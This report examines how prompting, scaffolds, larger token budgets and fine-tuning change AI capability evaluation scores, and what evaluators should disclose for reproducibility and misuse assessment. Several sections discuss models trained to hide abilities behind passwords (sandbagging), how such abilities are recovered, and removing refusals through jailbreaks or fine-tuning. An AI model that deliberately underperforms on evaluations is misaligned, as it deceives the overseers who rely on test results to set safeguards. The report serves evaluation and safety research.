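# Reporting Model Enhancements in AI Capability Evaluations: Reproducibility and Misuse Risk

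## What model enhancements are and why evaluators use them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers, governments and independent testers run these evaluations mainly to check for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. To find out what a model can do, evaluators often rewrite its instructions, give it tools, allow it many attempts or train it further. These additions to the trained model are called model enhancements, and the work of finding and applying them is called elicitation.

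Two tests from 2024 show the difference enhancements make. That year Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In its buffer overflow tests, a model reads a program with a memory flaw and must supply an input that exploits the flaw to make the program print a score it could never print in normal use. Meta's researchers gave each model the whole program and asked for a single answer in a fixed format that left no room for written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers concluded from the results of all the models and tests that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

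Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, then gave GPT-4 Turbo the same tests. With the original prompt it scored 0.02. With 20 attempts at each task it reached 0.20, but every success was partial, and the model could achieve it by varying the length of its input. They also ran the model inside Naptime, a scaffold they had built. A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory. Naptime let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt, and automatically checked whether the exploit worked. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt per task and 1.00 with ten.

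Meta's figure measures whether the model can produce a working exploit in one pass, without writing out its reasoning first. The Naptime figures measure what a skilled team can get out of the same model with a few purpose-built tools. Someone worried about a competent criminal needs the Naptime figures. Neither measures real hacking, because, as Glazunov and Brand point out, the test programs always contain a bug, whereas much of a security researcher's work is finding the right place to look.

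### The kinds of enhancement and who can apply them

The easiest enhancement is prompting, which means changing the instructions the model receives. Anyone who can type to a model can do it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, gives as examples prompts that encourage strategic thinking or split a task into parts. Adding one sentence is sometimes enough to raise a model's score. Meta's original instructions didn't say that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a line saying so, the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts in Naptime.

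Anyone can also ask the same question several times and keep the best answer. Evaluators often report the result as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. But repeated attempts help only if someone or something can recognise the right answer. This is easy for a software exploit, because the tester can see whether the program misbehaves. A person with no biology training who collects ten laboratory protocols may have no idea which one works, so pass@10 would overstate what the model offers them.

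Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter, internet access or a debugger let the model act as well as write. Many consumer chat products already include web search and code execution. Users who want to connect a model to tools of their choice usually need some programming skill and a developer account for the company's programming interface (API), which charges by use.

The same holds for scaffolds, which range from a simple loop that feeds the model its own errors to arrangements in which several copies of a model divide up the work and criticise each other. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes an elaborate scaffold, a research assistant for mathematicians built largely on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system solved 48% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 19% in Epoch AI's standard test setup,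 which gave the model a Python interpreter and capped the amount of text it could produce. The larger system had no such cap. The comparison is therefore between a modest scaffold and an ambitious one, and many published "baseline" scores also include some scaffolding.

Building a strong scaffold does not take a large company. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a pipeline for competition mathematics in which off-the-shelf models take turns as solver, grader and extractor of useful conjectures. On a test of mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 23.8% with a single call and 85.7% inside the pipeline. Running the pipeline with the cheapest of the models on 400 problems from another test cost about $1,000, or $2.50 a problem.

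A larger computing budget is also an enhancement, although it changes nothing about the model or its instructions. Evaluators normally cap the steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments models read and write) that a model may use. AISI explains that these caps keep tests affordable and comparable, on the assumption that extra budget would hardly change the score. Until recently that assumption was often fair, because many models got stuck early and further steps only added to the cost, but it is now a poor one for cyber tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI distinguishes two ways to use extra budget: on one long attempt, in which the model can explore and repair its mistakes, or on many short ones, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. One of AISI's simulated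 network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The barrier to this enhancement is its cost, which falls with the price per token.

Unlike the methods above, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It does this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Only people who have the weights can fine-tune without restriction. That could be the developer's staff, someone who has stolen the weights, or anyone at all if the developer has published them. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through their API but limit what customers can do. METR's *Resources*, a collection of guidance from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, says that evaluators could probably improve a model's performance significantly more with the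 weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's skill at a task, and it can also remove the model's trained refusals. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practices, some of these large AI companies keep "low-refusal" versions of a model solely for assessment, sometimes with extra training in the ability of concern. Outsiders cannot simply request these versions, but the Forum justifies testing them on the grounds that even people with few resources can currently reach similar abilities through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or basic fine-tuning.

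### Why evaluators enhance models

Success on a capability evaluation is stronger evidence than failure. A working exploit shows that a model can write one, but a failure may be due to a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a budget that ran out rather than a lack of ability. A developer who claims that a model cannot do something dangerous is relying on failures, so the strength of the claim depends on how much effort went into making the model succeed.

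METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines sort failures by whether more effort would remove them. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success. Other failures look like real limits, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should make an honest attempt to reduce these using a separate set of practice tasks, then accept the remaining failures. In a middle group, a fix for one task would cause problems on others. For example, more careful checking helps until it uses up the budget. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR describes the method as reasoned guesswork from experience and had not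 carried out a full evaluation with it. An evaluator who excuses real failures as spurious will also overestimate the model.

The people a safety claim is meant to guard against can also enhance models. METR argues that evaluators should consider fine-tuning wherever outsiders might obtain the weights or a developer's employees might modify the model. Even when the weights are secure, users of a widely available model will try more prompts and tools than any test team can anticipate. Some enhancements will not exist until after the test. In a companion study, METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for improvements that the developer, or malicious or reckless outsiders, might find later.

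METR's remaining reason is distrust of the developer. A company could in principle train a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping the underlying ability. This is harder to do if outside evaluators try to draw the ability out, though how much harder depends on the techniques they can use. *The Elicitation Game* describes models deliberately trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting techniques recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-writing task, so an evaluator with only chat access could have missed it.

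### Upper bounds and typical use

Some evaluations measure a model's typical performance, and others measure the most it can do. A hospital choosing an assistant for its staff, for example, wants to know how the model performs with the product's normal settings and safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, treats both aims as legitimate in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* and asks evaluators to choose one before they design the test. For typical use, the prompts should resemble those of real users, and average accuracy is a sensible measure. For an upper bound, evaluators may tune the prompt to each model, switch safeguards off and count the best of several attempts. They should tune the prompt on different questions from those used for the final score, or they will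 end up measuring how well the prompt fits the test. Meta's original buffer overflow test fits neither aim well because it forbade the model to reason, which few users and no determined attacker would do.

An upper bound on a model's capability also depends on who is using the model. AISI notes in its elicitation protocol that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. Evaluators use a threat model to specify the misuser's skills and resources and the harm they are concerned about. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines its adversary as a person with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field and no laboratory, who can query a commercial model repeatedly through its API. Evaluators would be wrong to test a fine-tuned model for that adversary, but they would need to include fine-tuning if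 the adversary were a state that might steal the weights.

Company policies tend to state the principle without giving details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one that promises fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding with resources scaled to "those available to actors in threat models". The graders gave it 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those actors had and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. Without this information, an outsider cannot judge whether the tests were thorough enough.

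Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do in real situations that the tests did not cover, even if it deliberately underperforms on the tests. Both use much the same techniques. This report is about human-bounding elicitation, because a published enhancement adds to misuse only if someone can copy it.

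For this purpose, a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and Redwood Research judges whether the team is adequate by comparing its labour and skill with theirs. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and are more skilled, but they are not more skilled than everyone who experiments with AI models and publishes the results. The test team can use those results as well as the terrorists can, so it can keep up by testing again as methods improve. Retesting helps only while the developer controls the model, because a developer who discovers a new danger cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

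Outsiders learn about most of this from the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes about a model and its tests. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, cites the bioweapons knowledge questions and hacking challenges in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To interpret the scores, readers need to know which enhancements were used, and another team needs the prompts, scaffold and settings to repeat the test. When evaluators try to get past a model's safeguards, the International Network asks them to document their methods and the effects they observed. A second laboratory could use that record to check the result, but a misuser who obtained it might be able to follow the same steps.

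## How much enhancements change a measured result

An enhancement can change a model's score by tens of percentage points without changing the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same test on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. Humans can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness ("harness" is another word for scaffold) and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

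The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses two features OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level with the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning effort set to none, and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7% run.

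OpenAI had tried the same change on an earlier model in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the test underestimates its model, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

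ARC Prize now reports both figures. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone assessing misuse would want the higher figure, since OpenAI offers both features to its API customers and advises them to use both.

Readers who don't know which harness produced a score can easily make the wrong comparison. Press reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the comparison itself. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the 92-point gap in the published comparison.

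### Larger computing budgets

AISI found a similar effect when it raised the token limit. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on private hacking tasks with far larger token limits than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an individual could afford it. Evaluators spend most of their money on repeating many tasks many times.

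Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so a tester who stops early misses a predictable gain. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a company's safety policy. On two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

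The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. AISI estimated that the strongest models on its cyber tasks had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Two institutes that tested the same models with different budgets could therefore disagree about the pace of progress.

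These results come from hacking tasks, and results differ in other subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests with the same simple scaffold. They raised the token budgets, let the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. They ran each model ten times on each task. The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget typical of published evaluations to the study's budget.

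| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
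| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The error margins on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The small gains on the software tests are partly due to the starting point, since evaluators already give models millions of tokens for this kind of work. AISI reported a rise of about 25% on the same two tests when it measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The typical budget for HealthBench is tiny, yet a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

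The amount of feedback can matter as much as the budget. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other half they did not. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the lower figure is generous, because they counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the tests. Like pass@k, a score with feedback overstates how useful the model is to someone who cannot recognise the right answer.

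### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a medical test may represent very different amounts of ability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing enhancements, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of compute *C* reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need training compute *C′* to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

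One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing a model a few worked solutions so that it reasons step by step. Google trained its PaLM model in several sizes, including 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (or weights), on the same amount of text. The computing needed for training grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the larger model took about 9 times as much (540/62). On a set of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion model more than the move to 540 billion parameters did, so the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much computing for training. The technique required no training, but it made each answer up to ten times longer and so more expensive.

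Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The gain from a single enhancement could vary widely from test to test. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and other tools, gained more than 20 on mathematics and factual knowledge but nothing significant on translation, even though it had a translator.

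Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single figure. Those researchers may have picked tests that favored their technique. A ratio can also be high because extra training barely helps on a test, so that even a small improvement from the technique produces a large number. The ratio has no meaning for a task a model cannot do at all without its scaffold, such as running laboratory equipment.

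The estimates are also out of date. They describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built some of the enhancements into their products. OpenAI, for example, now trains its models to reason before they answer, so asking them for step-by-step reasoning should produce a smaller gain than it did with PaLM. Eli and Joel, two researchers who studied the question for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how compute-equivalent gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, above all on how well different enhancements combine.

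### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

In a 2024 companion study, METR compared a developer's enhancements with an outsider's on the same tasks. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks that it had not used to develop its agents, such as repairing a server, building a small website, answering science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

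METR first changed the model while keeping the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The agent solved 5% of the tasks with the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and 30% with OpenAI's June 2023 version. METR gives the difference as 26 percentage points (the scores here are rounded), about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

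METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It changed the format of the model's tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. This agent solved 38% of the tasks, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

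METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders cannot easily make it dramatically more capable. Both effects may differ in size from what METR measured. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts would have narrowed the 26-point gap. METR's own improvements to the trained model might have been larger if it had not been limited to fine-tuning through OpenAI's restricted service and had tried several obvious techniques it left out. The tasks also resembled the work OpenAI had already trained the model to do, so a dangerous skill that OpenAI had neglected might have left more room for improvement.

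Some later comparisons of scaffolds support METR's conclusion. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested two commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on extensively. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own scaffold. It then recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than the plain loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce, and Codex gave a longer one than METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. One reason may be that the companies designed these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

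Published results on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, also suggest that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agents and their harnesses, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much richer one. The survey collected these figures from separate sources and covers only two scaffolds for the stronger model, so the smaller difference may be partly accidental.

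Changing the scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses even when it barely changes the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports the same pattern on 642 programming tasks, where Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. These differences can also affect the score when the evaluator sets a tight token budget, because a model in the less efficient scaffold uses up the budget sooner.

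Other results show that scaffolds still matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds across five recent models on a general assistant test. The results contradicted its preregistered prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the comparison, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, where its accuracy varied by up to 28 points.

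The measured advantage of Claude Code may depend on which scaffold it is compared with. METR found no advantage with Opus 4.5, but *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro results in which the same model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The two comparisons used different tasks and different alternative scaffolds, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

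METR's 2024 conclusion holds up best for teams that start with a well-trained model and a competent scaffold. They will probably gain little from polishing the scaffold further, at least on the kinds of task developers train for. The gain can be large if the first setup lacks something the model relies on, as when the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. The conclusion does not extend to computing budgets. In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but the models AISI tested two years later were still solving new hacking tasks after 10 million.

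### When fine-tuning uncovers an ability or damages it

Some abilities do not appear however good the prompts and scaffold are. *The Elicitation Game* used two ways of locking a model's ability behind a password. The first trained the model to give wrong answers without the password. The second added circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers and is intended to make the ability harder to recover (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

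The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password. They put solved examples in the prompt, wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it, altered its internal activity while it ran (activation steering), and fine-tuned it. On the multiple-choice questions, which were about dangerous weapons, the prompting methods worked against both kinds of hiding and combinations of methods worked better still, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning could recover the programming ability of the circuit-broken models.

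*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that this kind of fine-tuning often needed only a small number of high-quality demonstrations to restore a hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Without demonstrations, researchers could often recover the ability by rewarding good answers, but less reliably. All of these models hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals it developed in training. The experiments also do not estimate how often prompting misses an ability in commercial models.

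Fine-tuning can also lower a score, even when its purpose is to remove a model's refusals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cite two such tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model where the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to be purely helpful may degrade its performance, and they recommend testing both versions. Two results cannot establish the cause, but they show that a low-refusal version does not always score highest.

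Scaffolds can also lower a model's score. In its 2024 experiment, METR also ran GPT-4 in two popular open-source scaffolds that it had adapted to its own system, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small customer-service test in which changing one scaffold setting made GPT-4o fail 4 more of the 15 tasks. Sometimes the cause is a technical fault unrelated to the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the models a different copy of a programming tool from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the grader crashed after the model had rebuilt a component with the wrong copy.

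The same scaffold can help some models and harm others. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one made some models more accurate and others less. On a test of scientific data analysis, a specialised scaffold made the models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. They call the work a first pass and had an AI model carry out the analysis. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that the effect on rankings depends on the test. It measured how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The results ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from near 0 to 0.58.

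The same kind of enhancement can raise a score by 37 points, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the model, the task and the setup it replaces. Readers therefore cannot adjust a published score for a weak scaffold by adding a fixed number of points. They cannot correct for an enhancement unless the evaluator describes it.

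## What must be reported to interpret and reproduce a result

To interpret a score, readers need the evaluator to report which version of the model produced it, what help the model had, and whether the people in the threat model could give it the same help. An official deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards can do without the scaffold's source code. A second laboratory repeating the test needs that code and an exact description of every other condition, including the wording of the prompts and the settings of the server that ran the model.

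In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) treat reproducing a result and interpreting it as separate needs. They built a public database that checks what information accompanies published AI test results. For an ordinary test to count as reproducible, they require only two settings to be reported: the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also require the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A result can pass this check and still leave readers unsure what the test measures, so a separate check covers 28 fields, including the test's goal, scoring rules and known limitations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post on disclosure, lists accurate interpretation first among its reasons for sharing details.

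### Conditions a reader needs to know

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological tests, mainly serves readers who want to interpret a score. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns half a point on each for meeting a minimum or a full point for meeting a stricter level. Points depend only on the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well enough for readers to see its flaws. A detail counts only if it appears in the model report itself, because readers might miss it elsewhere.

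Four of the criteria deal with enhancements. Resource limits and sampling settings have their own row in the table, although STREAM includes them in the criterion on prompts, tools and scaffolds.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was the released one, and whether it had all its safeguards | If the testers used only other versions, an estimate of how the released model's ability differs |
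| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not try; where relevant, how far refusals affected the result |
| Prompts, sampling, tools, scaffold, fine-tuning | A list of the methods, with a brief description of each | A detailed account, including how the testers designed the prompts, examples if possible, and the fine-tuning data |
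| Resource limits and sampling settings | Nothing | The maximum time or tokens, and settings such as temperature |
| Ablations | Results under major alternative conditions, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for each condition, or a reason for running none |

A company may test a snapshot of a model before training has finished. Early snapshots are often less capable than the released model, so a reader who doesn't know which version the company tested may be reassured by a low score that came from a weaker model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to estimate the difference in capability. They would accept a comparison of the two versions on another test, or a short account of how their training differed.

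A reader who doesn't know about the safeguards can mistake a refusal for ignorance. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 50%, but it was right on 71% of the questions it attempted, and if it knew every answer it withheld, it could have scored 80%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the number of refusals. Unlearning, which is further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, creates a similar problem, because a determined person may be able to recover knowledge the model seems to have lost. If testers tried to bypass the safeguards, readers also need some measure of the effort, such as the hours spent, though developers may withhold the methods if they show them to an independent party.

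The tools and scaffold determine which threat model a score applies to. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the threat is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A score from a simple prompt and a web search tool applies to such a group directly, but a score that depends on months of specialist work on a scaffold may not. If the report doesn't describe the tools and scaffold, readers have to guess. A vague description is almost as bad as none. "Custom fine-tuning" could mean training on thousands of expert laboratory protocols, which could raise the model's skill, or on examples of compliance, which would mainly stop it from refusing. STREAM therefore requires a description of the data for full credit.

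STREAM, oddly, requires resource limits only for full credit. A developer could earn half a point on elicitation without reporting the token limit, although AISI found that a larger limit can raise scores on hacking tasks considerably. The limit probably matters less for the short question-and-answer tests that STREAM was written for, but reporting it still helps readers see what kind of test was run. STREAM's sample text allows 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per response, which is enough for a long answer but not for hours of work by an agent.

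Ablations show how sensitive a score is to its conditions. If one tool accounts for most of the dangerous answers, for example, a developer can ask who has access to that tool. McCaslin and colleagues also hope that routine reporting of ablations will discourage developers from publishing only the conditions that gave the most convenient result. STREAM usually doesn't count a change in sampling, such as taking more answers per question, as an ablation. It calls for changes that bear more directly on safety, such as different tools or weaker safeguards.

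### A worked example

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the ablation criterion with invented results for a fictional model. They give the mean scores with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much chance might have affected the means.

| Elicitation | Resource limit | Sampling | Mean score | 95% interval | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% | 68.8% |
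| More scaffolding | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% | 81.9% |

In a different example in the same paper, a hypothetical developer registers a threshold before testing. If the model scores below 60%, the score of human novices, the developer will treat this as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The test's multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill and would call for more testing. McCaslin and colleagues do not apply this threshold to their results table, and both are illustrative, but combining them shows how the choice of test conditions can change a safety conclusion.

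With standard elicitation and with more scaffolding, the whole interval lies below 60%, so the developer can rule the ability out. In the last row, the mean is above 60% and the interval runs from just below 60% to well above it. This doesn't establish that the model beats the novices, but the developer can no longer rule the ability out. If the developer published only the first row, the score would be accurate, but it would mislead readers into thinking the ability had been ruled out.

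The example also doesn't specify which statistic the threshold applies to. Even with standard elicitation, the highest score was 68.8%. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the highest score can deserve extra weight in tests of dangerous abilities, because a single harmful answer may do damage. They write that the best run came from a prompt with a slightly more academic framing. Anyone could copy that change, so a developer who reported only the average score would be hiding an easy enhancement.

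The causes of the gains are also unclear. The score rose 5.3 points with more scaffolding, but this could be chance. The two intervals extend 5.2 and 4.7 points either side of their means. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is 5.3 ± √(5.2² + 4.7²), or about −2 to 12 points. The score rose another 11.1 points from the second row to the third, with an interval of about 4 to 18, so that gain is probably real. But the testers raised the resource limit and switched to the best of five answers at the same time, so the table doesn't show which change was responsible.

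Two more rows would separate the effect of the larger budget from the effect of choosing the best answer: the mean of five runs at the extended limit, and the best of five at the standard limit. The distinction matters for misuse because anyone who can pay for the larger budget can get a gain that comes from it, while a gain from choosing among answers is available only to someone who can tell which answer is best.

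### Choosing the best of several answers

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, five independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. For a model with a 20% success rate per attempt, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

That figure assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that it has a 40% chance on half the questions and no chance on the others. Its average is still 20%, but its best-of-five score is only about 46%. If the model always solves one question in five and never solves the rest, more attempts add nothing. Readers can't work out a best-of-five score from an average, or the reverse, so the evaluator has to report both.

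The evaluator also has to report how they chose the best answer. In STREAM's sample text, the testers generate five responses to each question and keep the one with the highest score. They also generate up to three more, with different wording, for questions where the first attempts scored badly. Both steps use the grader, which has an answer key or marking guide that a user does not have.

A user who picks one of the five answers at random succeeds 20% of the time, the same as if they had asked once. A user who picks a correct answer half the time when there is at least one succeeds about 34% of the time. Only a user who can always recognise a correct answer, as a hacker testing exploits sometimes can, reaches 67%. STREAM's sample wording is good reporting because readers can see that the testers used the scores to choose, and can take that into account.

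The names of these measures can also be confusing. Pass@5 requires only one of five attempts to succeed, but some tests of agents use pass^5, which requires all five to succeed and measures reliability. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task would score nearly 100% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5.

### Tuning on separate questions

An evaluator who tries many prompts on the same questions and reports only the best score will overstate the model's ability. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% with each of 20 prompts, on a test of 50 questions. Each prompt's score will typically differ from 50% by about 7 points by chance. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 63% on average. On new questions, the prompt with the best score would average 50%.

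The inflation can be worse when evaluators read the failed answers and add prompt advice that happens to fit those questions. Someone misusing the model can also try many prompts on the one problem they care about, but they usually have no answer key for checking which prompt worked.

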